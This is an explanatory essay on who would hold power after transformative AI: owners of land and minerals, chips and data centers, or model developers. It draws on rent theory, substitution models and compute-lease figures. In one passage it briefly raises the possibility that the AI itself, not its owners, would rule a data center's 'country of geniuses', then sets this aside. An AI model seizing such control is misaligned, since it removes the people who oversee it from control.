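# Whether Physical Inputs or Model Weights Would Determine Power After Transformative AI

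## What the dispute is about

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) defines transformative AI as artificial intelligence that, together with robots, can do nearly all economically valuable work. A system that could do all office work but no physical work would not qualify. Nobody has built transformative AI. If somebody does, human labor will stop being scarce, and people may lose much of the income and political influence they get from being needed at work. Power would then pass to whoever controls the inputs that are still scarce. Economists, AI researchers and strategists disagree about which inputs those are. Some point to physical things such as land, energy, minerals and chips, others to AI models and the knowledge of how to make them, and others to governments and their armies.

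Suppose there are two rivals around the time transformative AI arrives. One has the best model but few chips to run it on. The other owns power plants and data centers full of chips but has only an older model. The first can produce a small amount of excellent work, and the second a large amount of somewhat worse work. It is not obvious which would win a market, and the outcome of a war would be even harder to predict.

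A milder version of the case already exists. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was short of capacity for its paying customers and rented all of Colossus 1, a data center owned by SpaceX. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the processors on which much of today's AI runs. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic by training its own model, Grok. In a passage of its stock-market prospectus reproduced by the blogger Willison (2026), SpaceX stresses that it can use its chips for Grok or rent them out. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' disclosures to the US securities regulator. The rent began at $1.25 billion a month, and under the terms that Anthropic filed in October it rises to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered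 everything. Either side may leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

These terms can be read as favoring either side. SpaceX told the regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. Both statements suggest that SpaceX is the stronger party. But Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that more than half of SpaceX's revenue now comes from renting compute to those two companies, both of which build models that compete with Grok. The two parties also differ from the imagined pair, because Anthropic has large agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft too, and SpaceX can train new models. The contract shows that a leading developer will pay a great deal for chips it does not own, but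 the price does not show who would suffer more if the contract ended.

### From the mine to the model

A long chain of firms and countries links mines to finished AI work. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses "AI supply chain" to mean the whole network of organizations that contribute to building or running AI, from hardware makers and data labelers to final users. Researchers still know little about how models, compute, money and talent flow through that network, the paper acknowledges, but the order of the physical steps is clearer.

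Miners dig up copper, cobalt, graphite and rare earths, and refiners, often in another country, purify them. Gallium, which chipmakers need in tiny amounts, has no mines of its own, because refiners recover it as a byproduct of making alumina. Some of these materials go into chips, and others go into the cables, turbines and batteries that produce, carry and store the electricity used in every later step. Chip factories, called fabs, use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. Advanced packaging then joins the logic chip to stacks of fast memory to make an AI accelerator. Operators install these accelerators by the hundred thousand in data centers with cooling and a grid connection.

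Compute means these chips and their use. Training a model uses compute, often for months, and produces the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone who has the file can run the model. Running it to do work is called inference, which uses more compute with every task. Algorithms are the methods and know-how for building and training models. They cannot be learned from the weights alone, so a thief who copies the file gets the current model but not the knowledge to build the next one. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. The users of models include companies, governments and armies.

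A chokepoint is a stage of supply controlled by so few parties that they can deny it to others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, looked for chokepoints by scoring the stages on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index adds up the squares of the holders' percentage shares, so a stage with a single holder scores 10,000 and a stage with four equal holders scores 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

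| Stage | Largest holder | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China | 99% | 9,804 |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 90% | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet chip-printing machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud data centers | top three firms | 63% | 1,410 |
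| Use of leading models | top developer | 19% | about 1,150 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration is mild among model developers, whom regulators scrutinize most, and severe near the raw inputs. His figure for models comes only from OpenRouter, a platform through which programmers switch between suppliers, so it omits customers who buy directly from one developer. He also counts firms at the model end but countries at the mineral end, so part of the contrast between the two comes from the change in units. When he counts leading models by the developer's country instead, the index for 2026 is about 5,500, on a provisional count through July, because nearly all of them come from the United States and China. The table counts firms at the chip stages, as it does for models, and those stages remain very concentrated.

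### Copying and building

Much of the dispute concerns whether an input can be copied. Anyone who has a model's file can copy it at almost no cost, and the original owner still has it, whereas two owners cannot each have the same acre or chip. A model thus stays scarce only while its owner keeps the file secret or the law stops others from using it. Even secrecy may not be enough, because rivals can work out similar algorithms independently or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that the first acquires some of the second's abilities. Much therefore depends on the length of the lag, the time between the first model to reach a level of ability and a rival's or open-weight model that matches it.

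However, copying a model does not supply the chips to run it. Actors with identical weights can each run only as much inference as their own compute allows. This is why the holder of the best model in the opening case has a problem.

The other property is whether investment can increase the supply of the input. Chips, fabs, power plants and robots are accumulable inputs, meaning that more spending produces more of them. Land is the standard example of an input that is not accumulable, and Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, rare-earth deposits and some unique datasets. The distinction matters because new supply, where it is possible, erodes economic rent, the income an owner gets from a thing's scarcity beyond what is needed to keep it in use.

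Sorting inputs into these classes is difficult. Korinek and Lockwood warn against mistaking capital that only appears fixed in the short run for a truly fixed factor, and they note that investment may uncover more rare-earth deposits. Akimitsu finds that, for every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves are less concentrated than refining, and refineries can be built. Minerals, which many writers group with land, may therefore belong in good part with factories.

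The dispute also depends on how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Two inputs are mainly substitutes when it is above 1 and mainly complements, which have to be used together, when it is below 1. If better algorithms can easily replace chips, the holder of the best model can get by with little hardware. If not, neither actor in the opening case can make up for what it lacks, and each has reason to trade with the other or steal from it.

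### Income, denial and coercion

People who argue about power after transformative AI often mean different things by "power". Sometimes they mean a large income, which economists describe with factor shares, the fractions of total income paid to the owners of each input, such as labor, capital or land. These shares have political consequences. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, as capital's share approaches all of income, the most a government can raise by taxing wages falls toward zero as a fraction of output.

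Power can also mean the ability to deny others what they need, as with gallium. Akimitsu uses the standard result that if an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's unit cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ percent. If, for illustration, gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price would raise the chip's cost by less than 1 percent. The seller of gallium collects very little from the AI industry and cannot do much harm by charging more. Refusing to sell could do much more harm, because a chip design that needs gallium cannot be made without it. Ranking the stages of the supply chain by revenue would put gallium near the bottom and would not show this power.

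People can also have an income without any power to stop production. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) make this point about proposals to share wealth once artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do all the work. A basic income would give citizens money from the machines but almost no say over them. At the other extreme, citizens would own particular pieces of equipment fitted with "kill switches", which would let them stop production much as striking workers do. Trammell and Ho do not claim that income without leverage must collapse. Rich countries have long supported the elderly and the disabled, whose labor the market values little.

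Coercion, the ability to make others obey by force or the threat of it, differs from both earning power and denial. The owner of a data center can deny others its use by switching it off, but a government can send police to switch it back on. A company may earn enormous sums and still be unable to resist the police. Conversely, a government that can seize a fab may be unable to run it without the engineers and suppliers who have left. Evidence about who earns the money therefore does not show who could stop the others from working, and neither finding shows who would give way in a fight.

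All this assumes that AI systems do what their holders want. *All Watched Over* (2026), a Windows on Theory blog post about ever larger data centers, asks whether the AI itself or the company that owns the building would rule a "country of geniuses in a data center". Most participants in the dispute set aside the possibility that the AI would rule, and the four positions below leave it out too.

### The transition and the long run

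Some of the disagreement is about dates. The transition is the period when AI can already do a great deal of work but chips and power are still short. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) attributes the current shortage to physical limits, with demand for compute "outpacing what terrestrial power, land, and cooling can deliver" in time. SpaceX hopes to sell data centers in orbit, so it has a motive to emphasize limits on the ground, but Akimitsu's figures for the American grid support its claim. A typical new power plant waits about five years for a connection, up from less than two in 2008.

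The long run begins once robots have built enough chips, power plants and other robots to end the shortages that only needed time to fix. An input, most likely chips, can be decisive during the transition but ordinary in the long run. Land is cheap relative to compute today but might become very expensive once everything else is plentiful. Writers who seem to contradict each other about chips and land may therefore have different decades in mind.

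The long run still depends on the transition, because whoever is ahead during the shortage may use the lead to settle what comes after. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, call the extreme form of this a decisive economic advantage, in which better AI, wider use of it and reinvestment of the proceeds feed one another until rivals can no longer catch up. In their model, this happens under some conditions, while under others the competing blocs converge. A five-year shortage could have effects lasting a century if rivals cannot catch up, but almost none if the blocs converge.

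### Four positions and four tests

The main positions are these:

- Owners of land, energy and minerals will hold the power, because robots can make more of nearly everything else.
- Owners of chips, factories and data centers will hold it, because no model does any work without compute and whoever has productive capacity can use it to build more.
- Developers of the best models and algorithms will hold it, because superior intelligence lets them design, earn or take whatever they lack; in the strongest version, Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build an AI far beyond human ability might disarm every other military power without bloodshed.
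- States will hold it, because they command armies, police and courts and can take any of these assets from its owner.

No one can observe the world after transformative AI, so the evidence comes from the present and the past, and it bears more directly on the transition than on the long run. Four tests use this evidence. The first is how fast models and algorithms spread. If the lag is short and stays short, whoever leads in models has little time to turn that lead into any other advantage. The second is how fast people can expand or replace the physical inputs, which shows whether a shortage is lasting or temporary. The third is who has earned the money so far, which measures income directly but other kinds of power only indirectly. The fourth is what governments have achieved by restricting access to an input, through embargoes and export controls, when their opponents had strong reasons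 to find a substitute.

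## The case for land, energy and minerals

Long before computers, economists argued that progress enriches landowners. The argument about AI is largely the same, with robots in place of farm laborers. Labor is expensive today because nobody can manufacture workers. Once somebody can, high prices should shift to what still cannot be manufactured, above all land, its minerals and the sunlight that falls on it. People who hold this view need not believe that land earns much now, because they expect it to earn a great deal once the other shortages end.

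### Rent and the worst land in use

The English economist David Ricardo explained in 1817 why some land earns a rent. In his example, three grades of land yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is eight bushels) for the same capital and labor. In a new country with plenty of the best land, farmers cultivate only that, and nobody pays rent for it because equally good land nearby is free. As the population grows, they run out of the best land and start on the 90-quarter land. A farmer now does equally well by growing 90 quarters on free land or by growing 100 on the best land and handing over 10, so competition among farmers drives the rent of the best land up to 10. When farmers move on to the 80-quarter land, the rent rises to 20 on the best land and 10 on the 90-quarter land.

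Suppose that each grade consists of a single farm. With two farms in use, output is 190 quarters and landowners get 10. With three, output is 270 and landowners get 30. Output has risen by less than half, while rent has tripled without the landowners doing anything, and farmers keep 80 quarters per farm instead of 90. But rent depends on the gap between good land and the worst land in use, so if somebody opens up a large new supply of good land, farmers abandon the worst grade and the rent of all the others falls.

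### How invention raises rent

That example depends on population growth. In *Progress and Poverty*, the 1879 book that made land taxation a popular cause, George argued that invention has the same effect even when the population does not grow.

The American journalist Henry George counted mines, fisheries and every other natural agent as land, and he applied the law of rent to all of them. He thought that manufacturing and trade yielded the highest rents, since the most valuable land lies in commercial cities. In a passage reproduced on the website Wealth and Want, he writes that nobody can take anything from the sea or enjoy the light of the sun without using land or its products. Things that people have made are not land, so the payment for a building is interest on capital, even if the tenant pays it together with the rent of the ground. By this definition, an oil field, a river that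 could drive turbines and a sunny stretch of desert are all land, while refineries, dams and solar panels are capital. The case for energy and minerals is therefore mostly the case for land, except where the shortage is of refineries or power plants.

The chapter *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth* begins with what people do with the labor that a machine saves. They could work less, but most want more than they have, so they produce more, and production takes land. George describes a man in his own city who boiled his own beans when he was poor and, once rich, kept a town house that filled a block, country houses, racehorses and a breeding farm. Supplying him then took at least a thousand times as much land as before.

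George also gives a numerical example. The worst land in use yields 20, which covers wages and interest and leaves no rent. Inventions then cut the labor and capital needed for any given output by a tenth. Land that used to yield 18 now yields 20 for the same labor and capital, so people bring it into use. Wages and interest stay the same, and the owners of better land collect the gain as rent. He admitted that the result depends on how much land of each grade is available. If there is enough land of grade 19 to employ everyone, cultivation stops there, and workers and investors keep half of the gain. If land of grade 18 runs short, people have to use still worse land and wages fall.

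He then argued that if machines did away with labor altogether, wages and interest would fall to nothing and "rent would take everything". Anyone without land would live "at the whim or by the mercy of the land owners".

The claim about interest is the doubtful part. Somebody has to own the machines, and a landowner without any gets nothing from the land. The machines' owners would earn no more than the cost of replacing them only if anyone could build more, so the argument holds only if robots can be accumulated and their makers compete hard. George also limited his claim to inventions that are "generally diffused". While only a few people use an invention, he wrote, they collect a monopoly return, as a patent holder does. A developer with a secret model would be in that position, so on George's reasoning the gains would go to landowners only after good models had spread.

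### Robots as workers

Whether land would replace labor as the source of most income depends on why labor earns most income now. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the standard explanation. A third hammer is of little use to a person with two hands. As people accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each pair of hands earns more, so capital's share of income in rich countries has historically stayed between 20 and 40 percent, however much capital people accumulated. Labor earns the rest because people can't accumulate it in the same way.

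Suppose that production takes only land and labor, and that a robot does exactly what a worker does. Let output be the square root of land times labor, with 100 units of each. Output is then 100, and landowners and workers get 50 each. Adding 100 robots raises output to about 141. Landowners now get 71, a gain of 21, while workers get 35, a loss of 15, and the robots' owners also get 35. The first robot earns almost all the output it adds, so landowners gain almost exactly what workers lose.

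If people could produce more of every input, this squeeze would not have to last. Robots and the inputs they work with would grow together, wages could hold up, and the economy could keep growing without further invention. But if people cannot produce more of one necessary input, it eventually limits growth, and its owners can collect the gains. Workers could lose even if factories needed almost no land, because they have to live somewhere and rich people can outbid them for homes in desirable places.

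Land also suits anyone who wants to hold on to power. It is hard to predict who is rich today from who was rich a thousand years ago. One reason is that the main productive resource has been people, and each generation makes its own choices, whereas land and machines stay with their owner. Trammell concludes that after full automation nearly everything will eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or their heirs, and among them to those who save the most. Machines need constant replacement, and research he cites finds that GPUs lose about 30 percent of their value a year, but land lasts without reinvestment. Whether simply holding land is profitable depends on how much the machines need it.

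### How much income would go to land

Economists usually answer that with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let T stand for land, X for all other inputs together, σ for the elasticity, and a for a number between 0 and 1 that sets land's weight:

Y = [a·T^ρ + (1 − a)·X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose that each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. Land's income divided by everyone else's is then a/(1 − a) × (T/X)^ρ. The amount of land stays the same. If the other inputs grow G-fold, this ratio changes by a factor of G^(−ρ), which equals G^((1 − σ)/σ). Writing s₀ for land's share of income at the start and s for its share afterwards gives

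s/(1 − s) = s₀/(1 − s₀) × G^((1 − σ)/σ)

Suppose land starts at 5 percent of income, so the ratio of its income to the rest is 1/19, and all other inputs grow 100-fold. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the ratio rises to 100/19 and land's share rises to about 84 percent. If the elasticity is 1, the exponent is 0 and land's share stays at 5 percent. If the elasticity is 2, the exponent is −1/2, so the ratio falls to a tenth of its starting value and land's share falls to about 0.5 percent.

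| Elasticity | Land's share of income | Growth of total output | Growth of landowners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 17-fold | 280-fold |
| 1 | 5% | 79-fold | 79-fold |
| 2 | 0.5% | 91-fold | almost 10-fold |

Landowners become richer in every case. At an elasticity of 2, their income grows almost tenfold, but everyone else's grows about 95-fold, so landowners would be far behind in a contest decided by relative wealth. At 0.5, the shortage of land would keep output from ever exceeding 20 times its starting level, however many robots people built.

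Land's share rises slowly if the elasticity is only a little below 1. At 0.8, the same 100-fold growth raises it only to 14 percent, and the other inputs would have to grow about 130,000-fold for it to reach half.

A low elasticity also makes it harder to assume that the other inputs grow 100-fold, because each additional machine would earn less than the last. At an elasticity of 0.5, that growth would cut earnings per machine to about 3 percent of their starting level. Suppose that machines initially earn 100 percent of their cost each year and that 30 percent of them wear out annually. Building more stops being profitable once annual earnings fall to 30 percent of cost. By then the number of machines has grown about 17.5-fold and land's share is about 48 percent, well short of 84 percent. If better technology makes machines cheaper, building can resume.

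Technology can also make land more productive. Doubling the power that an acre of solar panels yields has the same effect in the formula as doubling the acres. Trammell notes that most innovations have saved labor, which he takes as a sign that labor has been the bottleneck. By the same logic, once rents are high, inventors (or the AI systems that have replaced them) will concentrate on saving land.

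### What people buy when goods become cheap

The formula treats land as something that production needs. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, treats it as something people want for its own sake, such as a home in a good location, and asks whether cheap automated goods would make it more expensive. People in Song's model have a stock of general resources and own shares of an asset in fixed supply. They can consume the general resources directly, pay for the services of the fixed asset, or buy an automated good that firms make out of general resources. AI lowers the cost of making that good. With the preferences that Song assumes, people divide whatever they do not spend on the automated good in constant proportions between the other two uses, and it follows that

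total rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

Here M is total general resources, q is the cost of a unit of the automated good and X is the quantity people buy, so qX is total spending on it. The weights people place on the fixed asset and on general resources are β and γ. Rent therefore rises if and only if spending on the automated good falls, which a low price alone does not guarantee.

If M is 100, the two weights are equal and people spend 40 on the automated good, rent is 60. Suppose the good's price then falls to a tenth. If people already have nearly enough of it and buy only twice as much, their spending on it falls to 8 and rent rises to 92. If they buy 20 times as much, their spending rises to 80 and rent falls to 20. If they buy exactly ten times as much, spending and rent stay the same. The outcome depends on how quickly people tire of the good. In the symmetric version of the economy, the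 dividing line is again 1, here for the curvature of their utility. In simulations, the price of the scarce good rose by 7.1 in the model's units with curvature 1.8 and fell by 3.7 with curvature 0.6.

George would have expected the reverse. He thought landowners gain because people's wants are endless, whereas in Song's economy endless wants for automated goods hurt landowners, because people spend their money on those goods instead of land. But Song assumes that automated goods take no land to make. If robots need mines, factory sites and solar farms, demand for what they produce is also demand for land, and George's argument applies again. Song's result therefore applies better to beaches and city-center homes than to the sunny deserts and ore deposits that matter most for AI.

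In the same model, a fixed stock of compute can be one of two inputs to a good of which people want only a certain amount. As software improves, the same chips do more work, and firms need less of the other input to meet demand. Under the production function Song uses, competitive firms pay for chips in a fixed proportion to what they spend on the other input, so the payment for chips falls too. In the simulation, the rent on compute fell from 64.28 to almost nothing, although the number of chips had not increased. When the chips instead limit production to less than buyers want, buyers' willingness to pay goes to the owners of the chips, and the simulated rent rose from 445.50 to 606.53. A fixed stock of chips, and arguably of farmland, therefore stays valuable only while it holds output below what people want.

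All the figures come from simulations of invented economies. Song discloses extensive use of generative AI for the derivations, code and drafting, and the proofs had not yet been given a final check by hand when the working paper appeared. However, readers can check the rent formula by deriving it in a few lines from the assumption about preferences. That assumption is open to doubt, since nobody knows how people would divide their spending in such an economy.

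### The record so far

Landowners have not done well from the last two centuries of progress. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, find that less than 5 percent of global income goes to natural resources (energy and minerals in the ground, timber, cropland and pasture). The share has shown no trend over half a century in which the world's population doubled, even excluding fossil fuels, which account for much of the volatility.

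A flat share is hard to reconcile with a low elasticity. If the elasticity had been 0.5 and the other inputs had merely doubled relative to land, the share would have risen from 5 percent to about 9.5. Either the elasticity is closer to 1, or better seeds, fertilizers and mining methods made land more productive about as fast as people and machines multiplied. The difference matters because innovation that kept pace with a doubling of the population might not keep pace with robots. Eden and Kuruc asked whether a somewhat larger human population would be richer or poorer per person, and they limit their conclusions to populations near or within historical experience. Their work is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a 100-fold increase in the number of workers, even if it is the best available.

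In discussing the long run, they also divide the owners of energy into two groups. Fossil fuels get used up and people then have to turn to substitutes, so an oil field is a wasting asset. Sunlight does not run out, although only a limited amount is worth harvesting in any year, and sunny land should keep its value. According to Trammell, American firms are building data centers in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of the oil. This gives those governments bargaining power during the transition. They may have less afterwards, although their land is also sunny.

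The industrial revolution is the most obvious precedent. In Britain and elsewhere, wealth and eventually political power passed from a landowning aristocracy to a commercial middle class. George published his book when that shift was well under way, and he pointed to the machine-worked wheat fields of California and Dakota as signs of what was coming. Those fields also greatly increased the land available to the world's farmers, which by Ricardo's reasoning hurts the owners of older land. Someone who favors the landowners can answer that the industrialists' machines still needed workers, so much of the gain went into wages, and that this will not happen after transformative AI. That is a fair objection about workers, but it does not explain why landowners would do better than the owners of the machines.

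Housing provides the best evidence for the landowners' side. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit unless shocks or redistribution interrupt it. His argument requires capital to replace labor easily, and he relied on data from Britain and France, where capital's share of income dipped in the mid-twentieth century, when there was also less capital relative to output. Matthew Rognlie (2014), whose reply Trammell summarizes, found that the amount of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions once he allowed for depreciation and changes in the price of capital goods and left out housing. Equipment and other business capital thus earned a smaller share as they accumulated, as expected if they do not easily replace labor. The picture changes when housing, the part of capital attached to land, is left out.

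But the price of a house covers both a building and a site. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture at $920 an acre. Trammell concludes that most of a house's value usually comes from the building itself or from being close to other people, and he expects both to matter less when robots do the work. He acknowledges that the 5 percent share would be much higher if it included urban land. City land earns its rent mainly because employers, workers and customers need to be near each other, and robot factories may not. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, so a shift in value from city sites to deserts and ore deposits would hurt many people whose only land is the plot under their house.

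### When the world fills up

Trammell also expects the share of natural resources to rise to 100 percent if people approach the limits of technology and fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, but he thinks the share may stay low for a long time before then.

Capital mostly stays out of empty places today because they lack workers, especially skilled ones. Once robots can do the work, companies can build factories in the most remote and least educated parts of the world, and perhaps in international waters or space. Automation would therefore first add a vast amount of usable land to the supply, and existing landowners would have to compete with it. In Ricardo's terms, this is like farmers discovering a new continent of 100-quarter land, the most fertile grade in his example. Rent would start to climb only when good sites for the robots began to run out.

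"A long time" may be shorter than it sounds. If the stock of machines doubled every ten years, it would grow 100-fold in about 66 years. If it doubled every year, which would be possible at some of the growth rates people discuss for a fully automated economy, the same increase would take less than seven. Whether mines and power plants could expand that fast is a separate question.

Montana pasture could be this cheap even if investors thought land might eventually become the only scarce resource. If interest rates rise sharply during the transition, as they should when machines earn high returns, rents in the distant future are worth little today. At an interest rate of 50 percent, a dollar of rent ten years away is worth less than two cents now. Land could therefore stay cheap until shortly before the other inputs stopped being scarce.

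A country does not always grow rich from the resources within its borders. Trammell, drawing on Piketty, notes that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. He adds that even if the poorest countries owned every natural resource in the world, they would probably receive no more than 5 percent of global income for many years, perhaps forever. His point is about income, though, and a country that earns little from a resource can still gain considerable power from being able to refuse a sale, as with gallium.

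### Taxing land

In the chapter *Of the Effect Upon Distribution and Thence Upon Production*, George proposed to abolish other taxes and put the whole burden on the value of land. Economists have long liked the idea because a tax on land, unlike a tax on machines, does not reduce the supply or drive it abroad. Korinek and Lockwood find that a government that cannot tax consumption as heavily as it would like should raise the tax on fixed factors, such as land, until people who own more of them are no better off, on average, than people who own less. Their model has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which keeps land's share of income constant, so their argument for the tax does not depend on a forecast that this share will grow.

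A land tax can raise no more than the land's rent, because nobody will want to own an acre taxed at $1,100 a year if the most anyone would pay to use it is $1,000. At today's share, a government that took all the income from natural resources would collect about 5 percent of national income. Korinek and Lockwood put the taxes American governments now raise at about 25 percent of GDP. Urban land would add to the total. Trammell argues that governments can tax urban land heavily because it is hard for a large group of people to move all at once, but that the limit on revenue would fall back toward 5 percent if capital could move with complete freedom.

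Tax collectors also have to separate the value of land from the value of improvements such as irrigation, which markets price together. The owner of a site with a grid connection may earn a great deal now because others face years of waiting, but part of that income is the reward for having built early. Korinek and Lockwood call such income a quasi-rent, and taxing all of it away would discourage future building.

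Handing out land instead of taxing it has less predictable effects. In Song's model, a person's share of the fixed good is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and their share of the fixed asset. When the same people were rich in both, dividing the asset equally cut the Gini coefficient of access (0 is complete equality, 1 is complete inequality) from 0.23 to 0.12. When the asset had belonged to exactly those who were poor in everything else, the same reform raised the coefficient from 0 to 0.12.

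If the elasticity is low and the world does fill up, the most a land tax can raise grows with land's share of income, reaching 84 percent in the example with an elasticity of 0.5. Landowners would then receive most income, so they would have far more to spend on resisting the tax than they do now.

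## The case for chips, factories and data centers

Land earns little today, though that may change, whereas AI companies already pay billions for compute and still run short. More chips, chip factories and data centers can be built, so investment should eventually end that shortage. People who expect the owners of these assets to hold power are thinking mainly of the years before then. They argue that whoever has the most compute in those years will get the most work out of AI and can use that work to get further ahead.

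### A model needs something to run on

Weights and compute are nearly perfect complements. A second copy of a weights file adds nothing to the first, and chips do no thinking without a model to run. For a given model,

AI workers = available compute ÷ compute needed per worker

A rival that copies a model's weights gets a model as good as the owner's, but only as much AI labor as its own chips can run.

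In August 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel guessed that a gigawatt of data-center power could support about a million white-collar workers' worth of AI (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*). Suppose a developer has 5 gigawatts, and a thief with 100 megawatts steals its best model. The developer can run 5 million AI workers and the thief 100,000. If a job divides neatly among many workers, the developer finishes in a week what takes the thief almost a year. These sizes are close to real ones. The podcast's guest, Dylan Patel (no relation), whose firm SemiAnalysis sells research on the chip industry, expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. He put most of the leading Chinese developers at 200 megawatts or less.

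The guess assumes a model that can do a white-collar worker's whole job, which Dwarkesh Patel thought was still a long way off. It also assumes that the owner uses all the power to run the model, whereas real developers spend half or more of their compute on research and training. The shakiest assumption is the amount of compute per worker. By the figures in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, a megawatt of the Nvidia chips that OpenAI was renting in late 2025 does about as much computing as 945 of Nvidia's common H100 GPUs, so the guess amounts to roughly one H100 per worker.

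Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* starts from the roughly 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced each day on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5 would match the output of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for software tasks that would fill a person's working day, which gives only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This estimate counts only the kinds of task that GPT-5 could do, and works out to about 14 million workers per gigawatt. Dividing OpenAI's compute by an estimate of the human brain's computing power instead gives about 100,000 workers, or some 200,000 per gigawatt.

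| Workers per gigawatt | On 100 megawatts | On 5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (brain comparison) | 20,000 | 1 million |
| 1 million (Dwarkesh Patel's guess) | 100,000 | 5 million |
| 14 million (Epoch AI's median) | 1.4 million | 70 million |

The developer's lead is fiftyfold in every row, because the compute per worker cancels out. The lead would shrink to between 10-fold and 17-fold if the thief's chips were a generation newer than the developer's, since Dylan Patel estimates that the newest chips deliver three to five times the performance per watt of the last generation. It would grow if the developer had better software for running the model, because the stolen file does not include that software.

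Compute per worker affects whether a small fleet is enough. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers employ around 10,000 people combined, so even 20,000 AI workers as good as those people would be a formidable team. If a task takes a fixed amount of thinking, such as designing a weapon or finding a flaw in a bank's software, the thief can probably finish it too, but later. A fiftyfold lead matters most in contests with no fixed end, such as competition in a market or in research.

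A shortage of compute already limits how widely developers can offer their models and what they can train. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V4 model with open weights. Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 is here* reports that the company acknowledged its own service for the larger version, V4-Pro, was very limited for lack of high-end compute. Insiders quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the company postponed training a model that could generate more than text because it was short of compute and cash. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Anthropic was rationing access to Claude before it rented the Colossus 1 data center. On the day it announced the deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, without changing the model.

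Someone with chips but no model has an easier time than someone with a model but no chips, because fairly good models are available for free and gigawatts of power are not. Dylan Patel pointed out that anyone with a rack of recent Nvidia chips can download Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, and sell its use for more than the compute costs.

### How compute pays for more compute

A large fleet of chips also helps its user acquire a larger one. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel said that a leading developer has typically used 40 percent of its compute for inference, 50 percent for research experiments and 10 percent for training the models it releases. Inference earns money, which pays for more chips. Experiments lead to better algorithms, which get more work out of each chip. Training uses the added chips and better algorithms to produce a new model that customers will pay more for and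 that can help with the next round of research.

Dylan Patel's figures show how much a developer's ability to add computing power depends on revenue. Suppose a developer rents 5 gigawatts at $13 billion per gigawatt a year, or $65 billion in total, and uses 2 of them to serve customers. If each of those 2 earns $50 billion, a level he said Anthropic had reached, revenue is $100 billion. Leaving aside salaries and other costs, the remaining $35 billion rents another 2.7 gigawatts. If each earns only $30 billion, revenue is $60 billion, and the developer needs outside investors just to keep the capacity it has. A safety rule that delays the best models can push revenue per gigawatt toward the lower figure, and Patel thought such delays were already slowing the leading American companies.

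Research is the least visible part of the loop, and it may matter most. According to Dylan Patel, Anthropic had gigawatts available but used less than 200 megawatts for about two months to pre-train Mythos, its most capable model family at the time. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Patel says most of the other compute went to testing ideas. If he is right, someone with 200 megawatts could repeat the final run but would lack the compute for the experiments that showed what to run.

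Dylan Patel expected developers to keep moving compute from customers to research. Dwarkesh Patel doubted that shareholders would allow it. If a gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, a company with 20 gigawatts would give up $200 billion a year by moving another tenth of its capacity into training. Dylan Patel answered that boards would rather build artificial general intelligence because they expect it to be far more profitable.

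The loop has not yet produced an overwhelming lead in quality. Dylan Patel himself said that Chinese developers were not that far behind, given how little compute they have, and that the gap in compute did not matter much yet. He expects the gap to matter more once AI systems do most of the research, since each extra chip would then add a researcher. This forecast is reasonable, but nobody has yet observed the effect.

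### Who uses the chips

Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI began 2026 with 2 gigawatts of computing capacity and Anthropic with slightly less, and that the two would take about 30 percent of the AI compute added that year. He expected their share of new compute to be 40 to 50 percent in 2027, reaching half by the end of the year. If the trend continued, the two companies would control most of the world's usable computing power by late 2028.

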